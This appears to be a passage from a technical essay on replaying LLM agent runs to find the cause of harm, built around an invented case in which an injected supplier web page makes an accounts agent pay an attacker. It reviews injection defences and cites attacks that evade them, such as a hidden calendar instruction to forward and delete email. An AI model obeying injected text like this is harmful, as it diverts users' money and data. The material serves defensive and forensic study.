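In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the code that a 2024 version of GPT-4o had written in 71 failed runs, without calling the model. The runs came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 reruns matched the archive on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from expiry details in login tokens, which changed the printed text and little else. On database changes and test results alone, 66 matched with the recorded settings and 70 with the added resets.

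But in one run, both ways of rebuilding passed every check and still produced different states. The agent had logged in 20 times. One rebuild created a new login token each time, while the other created the same token each time. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token. The token still worked in the first rebuild but failed in the second, because logging out had cancelled the only token. An agent that continued from these two states could receive different responses to the same request.

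An investigator also needs to restore the state of the random number generator. A program usually computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The next number depends on the seed and on how many numbers the program has already used. If the generator is at the wrong position in its sequence, the rerun can differ from the original even when the agent's context and all the data behind its tools have been restored.

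### Pakhomov and Nijkamp's position

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent acted as it did because of something in its history should test the claim by rerunning the agent. The tester restores the agent and its environment to a point in the middle of the run, changes only the part of the history that the explanation names, and lets the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept an indirect method validated against such tests. Reading a finished transcript isn't enough, because a reader can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

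Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, three-quarters of which contain an attack. Among the attacked runs they could classify, responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions. Since 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack that way, the high share isn't evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses against local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is too wide to tell whether either route was more dangerous.

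Several researchers had already intervened on agents' histories. Pakhomov and Nijkamp complain that none of those they reviewed had reported a measurement of how often restored runs matched the original when nothing was changed. Shah's tool is designed to report this rate, but his paper gives no figure for it.

The standard is too demanding for some purposes. A developer who wants a rough idea of what to fix first may do well enough with transcripts. The standard is more reasonable when someone will lose money or a contract because of the answer.

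### The snapshot test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tested whether a restored state is as good as it looks. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tools can fail at random, and set the failure rate to 5% or 20%. A fixed script containing the correct answers, rather than a language model, called the tools and retried any call that failed.

They saved a snapshot at 24 points, restored each one into new processes, and compared what followed with the continuation of the original run. Hashes confirmed that the restored data was identical to the snapshot. Every process used the same seed as the original run.

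| Comparison | Points that diverged, 5% failures | Points that diverged, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy against the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the random stream's position also restored, against the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, against the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

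The restored copies matched one another because they all started at the same wrong place in the random number sequence. The original run had used some of its random numbers before the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how many. As a result, the copies' tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Repeating the earlier steps avoided the problem because it used up the same random numbers.

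So an investigator who restores five copies and concludes from their agreement that the replay is faithful could be wrong for most of the points tested. The investigator has to compare the copies with a run that didn't start from the same snapshot.

The final result didn't differ at any of the 24 points because the script kept trying until it succeeded, so checking only the outcome would have missed every divergence. The test also doesn't show whether such divergences would change what a real agent does, because a language model, unlike the script, may stop retrying after a timeout or skip the payee check. The experiment shows that identical hashes don't guarantee an identical continuation, but how much this distorts replays of real agents hasn't been measured.

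### Exact and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call their remedy a replay certificate. It records how often restored runs agree with a reference run when nothing has been edited, measured for the kind of replay that the investigator's question requires. The certificate applies only to the setup in which the rate was measured, so one for a given provider's model doesn't cover another provider's.

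In exact replay, the restored run continues exactly as the original did when given the same random draws. An investigator needs exact replay to say whether the logged payment itself would have gone elsewhere. Distributional replay requires only that restored runs produce the same outcomes at the same rates as the original setup would, which is enough to estimate p₁ and p₀ and so bound the probability of necessity.

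A replay can fail the exact test and still sample from the right distribution. In a version of the snapshot test without fixed seeds, restored runs diverged from the original at 11 and 19 of the 24 points. But two ordinary runs, with no restoring, diverged from each other at 13 and 18. The restored runs were therefore about as different from the original as another ordinary run would have been. Twenty-four points are too few to prove that the distributions are equal, but the result shows that a low replay agreement rate doesn't always mean the replay is faulty.

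The same is true of a real agent. If the accounts agent pays the attacker 80% of the time, two independent runs have the same payee with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Even a perfectly faithful replay can't match the original run more often than that on average unless it controls the random draws.

The replay agreement rate also depends on what the investigator compares. One setup in Khatchadourian's study reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For the invented payment, the investigator should compare who receives the money, because a legitimate payment would involve the same tool names.

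The replay also has to let the agent choose different tools from those in the log. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) replayed agent sessions to test the computers that run the models. The tools used at each turn matched the log at a rate of 0.87 to 0.90 when the software enforced the logged choice, and at a rate of 0.20 to 0.30 in free re-runs. Enforcing the choice makes sense for measuring server load, but it can't show what the agent would have chosen.

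### When a replay is too unfaithful to interpret

For an experiment they have proposed but not yet run, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would use a restored state only if it passes checks that they set in advance. Adapted to an incident, their approach gives a workable rule. An investigator should not interpret an edited replay unless all of these hold:

1. Every request before the edit matches the log, apart from differences that the investigator has listed and explained.
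2. Unedited continuations from the restored state agree with a reference that doesn't come from the same snapshot, such as a state rebuilt by repeating the earlier steps. For exact replay, the investigator sets a minimum rate of agreement beforehand. For distributional replay, it is a maximum difference between the two sets of outcomes.
3. Unedited replays reproduce the harmful action often enough that the edit could visibly reduce it.

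The last condition matters because the log contains only one run. If the agent pays the attacker in none of 50 baseline replays, the original payment may have been a rare outcome, or the rebuilt context may lack something that caused it, and the replays can't show which. Running the edited version wouldn't help, because the payment rate is already zero and can't fall. The investigator should first look for missing context, and report the test as inconclusive if none is found.

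Hosted models may never pass an exact replay test, because neither the company using them nor an outside investigator can control the batches or, in many cases, the seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be unavailable for such models. Most companies use hosted models, so requiring exact replay would exclude most real incidents.

They ask for distributional replay instead. I think this is right in principle for most investigations, because the original run was subject to the same rounding and batching.

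Fresh noise of the same kind doesn't bias an estimate of how often the agent pays the attacker, but the investigator can no longer say what would have happened in that exact run.

The answer is valid only if the model has not changed since the incident. A company can partly check this by replaying ordinary invoices that the agent handled around that time and seeing whether it still treats them the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want evidence that such a check would detect a real difference, because a handful of matching results could otherwise mean that the check is too weak.

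Once the provider has withdrawn the model, investigators can no longer rerun the agent on the rebuilt context. Liu and Lu's method still works, because it executes old actions without calling the model, but it can show only what the tools would have returned, not what the agent would have done after reading a clean page. Running a newer model on the rebuilt context shows how that model behaves, and it may refuse to pay the attacker only because its developer has made it harder to fool. A company that uses a hosted model should therefore run its baseline and edited replays soon after an incident, while the model is still available. With an open-weight model, it can keep a copy and run them later.

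## Choosing what to put in place of the suspect input

Once the unedited replays pass their checks, the investigator chooses a replacement for the suspect input. No replacement is neutral, because the agent can react even to a blank page. The investigator is therefore comparing the agent's behavior under two inputs, the logged one and the replacement, and a different replacement can give a different result.

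The choice of replacement matters in the hard case, where the attacker's email is also in the context and the agent pays the attacker 80% of the time when it sees the altered page. The table gives invented payment rates for three replacements and the probability of necessity (PN) that each rate implies under monotonicity.

| What the agent reads instead of the altered page | Rate of payment to the attacker | PN |
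|---|---|---|
| No page at all | 30% | 62.5% |
| The altered page with the command removed but the false account number left in | 70% | 12.5% |
| The page from before the break-in | 10% | 87.5% |

Without the page, the agent has only the invoice and the email, and it sometimes relies on the email. The old page protects the company better than no page because it contradicts the email. Removing only the command leaves the false number on the supplier's own site, where the agent still reads it and usually uses it.

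All three figures can be right because they measure different effects. Deleting the page measures what the page added to the invoice and the email. Removing the command measures the effect of the wording. Restoring the old page measures the effect of the break-in on what the agent read, which is closest to what the company that lost the money wants to know.

### Six replacements and what they test

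| Replacement | For the supplier's page | For the payee check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty page | An empty response | Does the agent pay the attacker without this input? |
| Neutral text of the same length | Text about the supplier's delivery areas | A receipt that gives no result | Did the content matter, or only the fact that the agent had read something? |
| The same input without the inserted instruction | The page minus the attacker's text | No equivalent, since "verified" is not an instruction | Did the inserted words matter? |
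| An earlier version | The last copy from before the break-in | A stored response to the same query, if there is one | Would the agent have acted differently if nobody had changed the input? |
| What the specification required | The supplier's real bank details | "No match" | Would a correct input have prevented the payment? |
| The same words from another source | The attacker's text in a stranger's email | "Verified" in a line on the supplier's page | Did the agent rely on the source? |

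Deleting an input is quick, but the agent can often tell that something is missing. An empty result from a payee check looks like a fault, and agents often react to faults, so if the agent then stops, the investigator can't conclude that the word "verified" had persuaded it to pay. The investigator could instead remove both the agent's query and the response, as if the agent had never run the check, but in a run-forward replay the agent may run it again.

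Neutral text of the same length keeps the context from getting shorter, which matters because a long context can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of edit a placebo. It keeps the number of tokens and turns the same but makes the content inert or idealized. One of their examples is an experiment by Liu and colleagues on agents playing repeated games in which they chose whether to cooperate. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history stayed the same length, so length alone can't explain the low cooperation.

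But a record of steady cooperation is also an example to follow, so that experiment can't separate the effect of removing bad rounds from the effect of adding good ones. Filler for the supplier's page should be more neutral, such as text about delivery areas rather than about how carefully the supplier guards against fraud.

Removing only the attacker's text is the narrowest edit to the page. The investigator needs to know exactly what the attacker added, which a comparison with an earlier copy will usually show. The investigator must also decide whether to remove the whole addition or only the words that give an order. In the invented figures, the payment rate is about 10% with one choice and about 70% with the other.

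An earlier copy of the page might come from the supplier's backups, a public web archive or the log of a previous payment. Restoring it undoes everything the attacker changed, including changes the investigator has missed. It also undoes any legitimate changes the supplier has made since, so the investigator should use the last copy from before the break-in. The copy has to pass through the same browsing tool as the original. An old payee-check response is useful only if it answers the same query. Last month's "verified" response does not, because it referred to the supplier's real account.

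For the payee check, the investigator should usually substitute the response that the service's own specification required. If the specification requires "no match" whenever a name and an account number don't belong together, the investigator returns "no match" in the documented format and leaves the altered page in place. But if the specification also allows "unable to check" for banks the service doesn't cover, and the attacker used one of those banks, then the correct response was "unable to check", and the agent might well have paid after reading it. Substituting a stronger warning than the specification required would test the agent with a better service than the one the company bought.

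All these edits start from the harmful run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe the reverse, putting an error into a history that didn't contain one. The investigator could take the log of an ordinary payment to the supplier, substitute the altered page, and count how often the agent sends the money to the attacker. That frequency estimates the probability of sufficiency and would help the company judge whether its other payments were at risk.

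The replacement also has to fit the rest of the agent's situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against combining a repaired history with a world that the error has already damaged. To show how much such damage can matter, they cite ChainSWE, a benchmark on which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when they inherited one from earlier work. In the invented case, the agent might already have registered the attacker's account at the bank under the supplier's name. If the investigator restarts after that point with a clean page, the page and the bank's records will contradict each other, which would not have happened whether or not the break-in occurred. The investigator should restart before the registration or correct the bank's records as well.

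### The same words from another source

An investigator can keep the words and change where they seem to come from. For example, the investigator could restore the clean page and put the attacker's text in an email from an unknown sender. If payments to the attacker become rare, the text probably worked only because the agent trusted the supplier's site. For the payee check, the investigator could put the word "verified" on the supplier's page and have the service return only a receipt.

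Models can respond very differently to the same words from different sources. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted wrong statements, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They then repeated the statement in a user message, a tool response or a block labelled as memory, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong, and compared this with how often it did so when they asked for the audit without repeating the statement.

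The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of them, at least one of the new labels raised the rate by a statistically significant amount, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. A label's effect depended heavily on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, a copy in a tool response raised the rate by only 3 points, while a copy in the memory block raised it by 87.

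The original statement stayed in the model's reasoning, so the model read it twice and the swap was not pure. To check the effect of repetition, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in the model's reasoning too, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Formatting had a larger effect. On Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 16.7% with no second copy, 40.0% with a copy inside meaningless tags, and 70.0% with a copy in the memory block. An investigator who moves the attacker's text from a page to an email should therefore keep the format as similar as possible, or test the change of format separately.

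Chen and colleagues measured whether models pointed out a mistake. The models' final answers changed much less than their rate of pointing out the mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how often changing the source would redirect a payment.

Other instructions can change how much the source matters. On tasks they had originally solved, the models adopted a wrong statement from outside their own reasoning at most 3.3% of the time. For one model, adding a sentence that told it to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised the rate to 70%. If the company's system prompt had told the accounts agent to accept the payee check as final, moving "verified" to another source could have a large effect. That instruction would then be part of the explanation, and the investigator could test it by editing the system prompt separately.

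### When the replacement removes facts the task needs

A replacement can remove information that the agent needs for its legitimate work. Suppose the company requires the agent to confirm bank details on the supplier's website before paying, and an attacker has altered that page. If the tester deletes the page, the agent pays nobody, including the attacker. But deleting an unaltered page would also have stopped a legitimate payment. The result shows that the agent needed some page in order to pay, but not whether the attacker's changes mattered.

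To detect this problem, the investigator should record whom the agent pays in every replay, including those in which it pays no one. If payments to the attacker become payments to the supplier, the agent can still do its job with the replacement. If they become refusals or questions to the employee, missing facts may explain the change. The investigator can also make the same edit in the log of a legitimate payment. If the agent stops paying there too, the investigator can't use the edit to distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

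Even careful rewriting can lose useful facts. AttriGuard, the live defence, uses rewritten tool outputs only to check the agent's actions. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, He and colleagues found that the agent completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks when it worked from the rewritten outputs alone, compared with 70.6% in the normal setup. They warn that the agent may miss details it needs for a tool call, or fill in the call less accurately, and that these errors can build up over several steps.

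### When the replacement adds help

A replacement can also give the agent an advantage it would never have had. Suppose the investigator restores the clean page and adds a banner warning of payment fraud, and the agent pays the supplier every time. The banner might have had the same effect on the altered page, so the replay shows that a warning could have prevented the loss, but not that the attacker's text caused it.

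Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, describe a method that is useful for repairing failed runs but easy to misread as a test of cause. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K corrected versions, where K is 3 in the main experiments. The method then works out whether the run would succeed with each correction, and gives the step a causal responsibility score:

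CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1 … K of 𝟙[the run succeeds with correction k]

𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a step scores 1 if at least one of its three corrections works. On four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

Taking the best of three makes the score a poor measure of cause, though it makes sense for a developer, who needs only one correction that works. Suppose each correction has a 30% chance of rescuing the run, whether or not the original step contributed to the failure. The score will then be 1 with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The score also includes no comparison with reruns that leave the step unchanged, so if a run failed by bad luck and would usually succeed on a second try, many of its steps could look responsible.

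The corrections can also contain outside knowledge, because the prompt for the model that writes them includes the correct answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer from the prompt, the share of corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions. The share barely changed on arithmetic and rose by 6 points on programming. So about a third of the successes on the search questions depended on an answer that the original agent never had.

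CausalFlow reran code only for the programming benchmark. For the other three, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues reviewed 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks by hand and upheld 91% of the clear cases on one and 86% on the other. This supports the claim that most of these repairs worked, but it doesn't show that the repaired step had caused the failure.

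In the invented case, the model writing the corrections would have the supplier's real account number. Asked to correct the payment step, it would probably write a payment to that account, and the step would score 1 whether the altered page, the attacker's email or a copying error had misled the agent.

A placebo can help expose this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, and its controls include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. If these controls work as well as the real repair, the repair's content can't explain the rescue. For the payee check, an investigator could compare "no match" with an equally prominent notice about scheduled maintenance. If the agent stops paying in both cases, it may be reacting to any interruption.

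### Masked re-execution

Defences that replay the agent while it is working, such as AttriGuard, have to choose the edit automatically, usually without knowing whether an attack has occurred. An investigator can reuse the replay step after an incident.

MELON, published in 2025, is an earlier defence of this kind. It hides the user's request, keeps the tool outputs, and runs the agent again. If the agent makes a similar tool call without the request, the tool outputs probably caused the call. This method edits the trusted input and leaves the suspect one unchanged, so it tests whether the suspect input was enough by itself to cause the call.

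That works for an attack that adds its own task, such as an instruction to forward a passport number. It works less well for the invented payment, because without the employee's request to pay an invoice, the agent may have no reason to send money. The payment would then be missing from the masked run, and MELON could wrongly attribute it to the request rather than the page.

In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared MELON with their own defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. With MELON, average attack success ranged from 0.95% to 1.90% on three models. But the agents completed the user's task while avoiding the attack in only 28% to 41% of attacked runs.

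### AttriGuard's three rewrites

AttriGuard leaves the user's request unchanged and rewrites the tool outputs. It uses three kinds of rewriting, each targeting a feature that can make a text work like a command.

| What the rewrite does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns structured data into prose | {"amount": 100, "to": "X"} | The amount is 100 and the recipient is X. |
| Turns direct address into a report | You should send the report. | The text states that the report should be sent. |
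| Weakens claims that an action is necessary | Payment to A is required to complete this task. | The text claims that payment to A is relevant to the task. |

The agent writes its tool calls as structured data, so text already in this form may be especially effective at triggering a tool call. The main tests used only the rewrites for structured data and direct address.

AttriGuard blocks the original tool call if the agent no longer uses the same tool in the re-run, and allows it if both the tool and the arguments match. If only the tool matches, another language model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. In the invented case, that model might have to compare a payment to the attacker's account with one to the supplier's, knowing only that the employee had asked the agent to pay the invoice.

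He et al. report that AttriGuard held attack success to 0% on four models under static attacks, which use fixed wording. It reduced ordinary task completion by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (6.6%).

How the input was rewritten changed the verdict on some calls. With GPT-4.1-mini, turning structured data into prose left 12.2% of attacks successful, because the harmful call still appeared in the re-run. Also rewriting direct address reduced this to 0%. In those cases, an investigator who used only the first edit would have concluded that the outside text had not caused the call.

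Normal variation between runs can cause the opposite mistake. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than without it. He et al. attribute this to harmless differences between the original run and the re-run, which AttriGuard wrongly treated as effects of an attack. An investigator can measure such differences with baseline replays, but a live defence that re-runs each step only once has no way to measure them.

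### AgentSentry's four conditions

AgentSentry varies both the user's request and the tool output. In two of its four conditions, it replaces the request with a fixed question about whether the content the model has read is meant to direct it. The model must quote any passages that are. AgentSentry then deletes those passages from the tool output and runs the agent again.

| Condition | User's request | Tool output | What it would test in the invented case |
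|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The employee's request | As received | Does the agent propose paying the attacker? |
| Masked | The fixed question | As received | Does the page contain an instruction to pay the attacker? |
| Masked and cleaned | The fixed question | With the quoted passages deleted | Does that instruction disappear with those passages? |
| Cleaned | The employee's request | With the quoted passages deleted | Does the agent still propose paying the attacker? |

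The actions the agent proposes in these runs never take effect. An investigator would mainly want to compare the payment rate in the original condition, p₁, with the rate after the deletion, p₀, by taking the difference p₁ − p₀. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once per decision, so each rate is either 0 or 1. An investigator has time for many more runs than a live system, which may have time for only one per condition.

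AgentSentry raises an alarm if the deletion removes both the agent's proposed action and the action found in the content during the masked run. It also checks for influence that builds up over three successive tool results, and for an injected action that the agent takes later.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to read the user's email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The masked run detects the instruction as soon as the agent has read the calendar. When AgentSentry deletes the instruction, the agent's next two actions, looking up a contact and creating the lunch event, stay the same, but the third, opening the unread email, disappears. The instruction was in the context for all three decisions but affected only the last, so an investigator has to run the test for the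 action that did the harm.

With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max) succeeded. Without a defence, average success rates were 26% to 39%. Agents completed the user's task and avoided the attack in an average of 76.1% of attacked runs. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks. These results may not hold for newer models. In a separate test on longer runs, where the injection could affect the agent many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

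The amount of text deleted also mattered. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 19 attacks they had designed to get past it, all of which worked on an undefended agent. Two succeeded, compared with six when AgentSentry deleted only half of each suspicious passage. If an edit makes no difference, an investigator should therefore check whether part of the instruction was still there.

### Blocking an attack and finding a cause

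These systems are live defences, and blocking attacks on a benchmark does not show that they can attribute harm after an incident, because a defence can stop an attack without identifying its cause. Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that limits an agent to a list of approved tools. It stopped every attack on Qwen3-Max by preventing nearly everything. It interfered with 95.88% of harmless tasks, and the agent completed only 6.19% of them.

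Benchmark results also depend on the set-up. When Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard on three models, average attack success was between 1.54% and 7.26%, and AttriGuard wrongly intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Their models and some of their attacks differed from those of He and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But a company can't use either set as the error rate for its own agent.

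A direct test of attribution would use runs in which researchers had planted several inputs and knew which one changed the action, then count how often the method identified that input and how often it wrongly identified a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this with 19 attacks, and AgentSentry located 17 of them to within one tool result of the right point in the run. But the sample is small, and finding the right point is easier than choosing between several suspicious inputs that the agent read at about the same time.

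Both attacks that got past AgentSentry used a false recipient that looked like ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their replay can't show whether a plausible value is true. The same weakness would appear in the invented case if the attacker had written only that the supplier's bank details had changed. AgentSentry would probably find no instruction to delete, so the false number would stay in the context, as it would with AttriGuard.

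A live defence usually can't correct the account number because it doesn't have the real one. After the incident, an investigator can ask the supplier for its account details, restore the earlier page, and work out what the payee check should have returned. The investigator can then use these replacements to test the effects of false statements as well as instructions.

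## Measuring the change over repeated runs

Suppose the investigator restores the supplier's page and runs the agent once, and the agent pays the supplier. In the hard case, where the attacker's email is also in the context, the investigator would see a changed outcome 20% of the time even if the edit did nothing, because the agent sometimes fails to pay the attacker with the altered page too. With the clean page, the agent still pays the attacker in 10% of runs, and a single run like that would wrongly suggest that the page had no effect. A changed outcome is 4.5 times as likely if the page matters this much as if it doesn't matter at all (90% against 20%), so one replay is some evidence, but not much.

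Real agents recover by chance often enough for this to matter. Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at a random step, repeated the agent's own action, and let the agent continue. It succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations, so an edit with no effect at those points would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. When the same runs restarted just before their first irreversible action, the success rate averaged only 3.5%, partly because they had selected runs that rarely recovered from there. Baseline replays therefore have to start at the same point as the edited ones.

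### Fifty runs with each page

The investigator doesn't know that the true rates in the hard case are 80% and 10%, and can only count. Suppose that 50 run-forward replays with each page, all starting when the agent opens it, end like this:

| Who receives the money | Altered page (baseline) | Clean page |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 41 (82%) | 3 (6%) |
| The supplier | 5 (10%) | 45 (90%) |
| Nobody | 4 (8%) | 2 (4%) |

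Another 50 runs would give slightly different counts, so each rate needs an interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For a rate like this one, Shah uses the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 69% to 90% for the altered page and 2% to 16% for the clean one. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would put the clean page's lower bound below zero.

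The rates differ by 0.76, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 0.60 to 0.85 for the difference. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity is 0.76/0.82, or about 0.93. If the true rates were at the least favourable ends of their intervals, 69% and 16%, the probability would still be 0.77. The investigator can conclude that the altered page was probably necessary for the logged payment, but the estimate isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.93 from, say, 0.88. Nearly all the payments that no longer reach the attacker go to the supplier instead, so the clean page hasn't stopped the agent from doing its job.

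Five runs with each page would support a much weaker conclusion. The closest counts, 4 of 5 and 0 of 5, look even more impressive, with a difference of 0.80 and a probability of necessity of 1, but their Wilson intervals are 38% to 96% and 0% to 43%. These intervals overlap, and their least favourable ends are compatible with no effect. An unlucky investigator might instead get 3 of 5 and 1 of 5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With true rates of 80% and 10%, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would miss the effect in about 46% of experiments this small.

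*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two sets of five runs from the same algorithm can look as if they came from different distributions. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, repeating the agent's own action at step 42 rescued the run in 3 of 5 continuations, while repeating it at step 43 did so in 1 of 5. Five runs at each step are too few to tell whether the extra step mattered. Five continuations are enough for their benchmark because it averages over 62 failures, but an investigator usually has only one failure to examine.

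The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect, and halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten runs for each combination it tested, but it reports wide intervals for individual combinations and recommends at least 30. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for coding agents on a 500-task benchmark. In their calculation, detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. If the altered page had raised the rate of bad payments only from 10% to 15%, the investigator would need about 700 runs with each page for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

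Extra runs help only if each is sampled independently. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that identical reruns add no statistical significance. If the replay software uses the same seed every time, 50 runs that end in the same payment may provide no more evidence than one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repetition, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that the variation between runs never shrank at temperature zero and sometimes grew. The investigator should keep the original sampling settings and change the seed for each run.

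### When two actions count as the same

To count how often the harmful action recurs, the investigator needs a rule for recognizing it. Each obvious rule produces a different kind of error.

| Rule for a match | Mistake it allows |
|---|---|
| Same tool | A payment to the supplier counts as a repeat of the payment to the attacker. |
| Same tool and exactly the same arguments | A payment to the attacker with a differently worded reference counts as a new action. |
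| Same meaning, according to a judge model | The judge may lack the facts it needs, or give different verdicts on similar calls. |

The first rule would miss the page's effect in the payment test, because the agent pays somebody in 46 of the 50 runs with the altered page and in 48 of the 50 with the clean one. The second rule could show an effect where there is none. If the agent words the payment reference differently each time, even an irrelevant edit would seem to have prevented the logged payment.

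Agents often vary in small ways between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ten runs under the same conditions produced 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool calls on average. Even when there were more than two sequences, they often used mostly the same tools in a slightly different order.

AttriGuard's check on each re-run, which He and colleagues call a survival test, combines all three rules and uses a judge model only when the tool matches but the arguments don't. When they removed the judge and required an exact match, AttriGuard still stopped every attack they tested. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 70.6% to 64.7%, because AttriGuard now treated harmless differences in wording as signs of an attack.

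The judge can't know that an account belongs to an attacker, but an investigator knows this after the incident and can use a simpler rule based on whether any money reached that account. Shah also prefers fixed rules for outcomes, since a judge model adds its own noise. The rule should cover ambiguous cases too, such as a payment that the agent prepares but leaves for a human to approve.

### Fixed-history and run-forward counts

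The counts of 41 and 3 come from run-forward replays. In fixed-history replays, the reply "verified" would still be in the context, and the count with the clean page might be 30 of 50 instead of 3.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found that an agent can recover information from its own history in this way. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, as it used live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. When they added noise to the model's internal representation of the list, its choice changed only if it had no other source for the information. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and it recovered the element from its record of past actions.

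A fixed-history replay isolates one decision well because all the earlier actions match the log, so a difference in the next step comes either from the edit or from ordinary sampling. Even then, timing can cause false differences. An agent may make two independent calls in one step during the original run but leave one for later in the replay. He et al. reduce this problem by telling the agent to make all independent calls together. Without that instruction, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 67.0% to 64.4%. An investigator can't add such an instruction without changing the context, so it is better to run the replay a few steps further to see whether the missing call appears.

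Some effects come too late for a fixed-history replay to catch. If the page had told the agent to save the attacker's account as the supplier's default, the next step might look normal and the money might not be lost until the next invoice. Similarly, *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that editing a finished trace can't show whether an agent searching for information would have carried an error forward or recovered from it, so its experiments resume the agent live after the edit.

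Run-forward replays catch delayed effects, but the edited run can soon diverge from the original. Aghzal and colleagues took the valid action their web agent had chosen at its first step, removed it from the list of actions, and let the agent continue. Over the next three steps, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28.1%, 22.2% and 27.3% of the time. After one step, the pages in the two runs had a word-overlap score of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

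Some of this drift was inevitable, because the edit forced the agent to act differently at the first step. The comparison has no unedited reruns, so we can't tell how much the runs would have drifted without the edit. Aghzal and colleagues wanted to compare the model's internal activations between runs that differed in only one respect, but drift made the pairs useless for this after a single step. The edit was also meant to make the agent choose an action that wasn't on the list, and it did so in only 38% of cases.

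Drift affects the payment test less because that test compares who receives the money rather than what the agent does at each step. Two runs can visit different pages and still both pay the attacker. The investigator can use run-forward replays to measure the page's total effect on the payment, and fixed-history replays at successive steps to find where the page began to change the agent's choices.

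### Finding the decisive step

An investigator may not know where in a long run to start. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* searches for the decision that led to the harm using do_resample, which draws the agent's action again from an unchanged context. The test of the supplier's page uses another of the paper's five operations, do_observation, which replaces a tool result.

For each step, the software keeps the earlier actions as logged, samples that step again, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times, then compares the rate of bad outcomes with the logged run, where the bad outcome occurred. It calculates a Wilson interval for the rate. For the difference, it calculates a bootstrap interval by recomputing the difference on many random resamples of the results.

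This comparison is confounded because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the accounts agent opens the page, submits an account number to the payee check, and pays. Its only uncertain choice is which number to submit. It submits the attacker's number 80% of the time, and once the check returns "verified" it always pays that account.

| Step redrawn | Steps that follow afresh | Rate of payment to the attacker | Change from the logged run |
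|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the page | Check and payment | 80% | −20 points |
| Submitting a number | Payment | 80% | −20 points |
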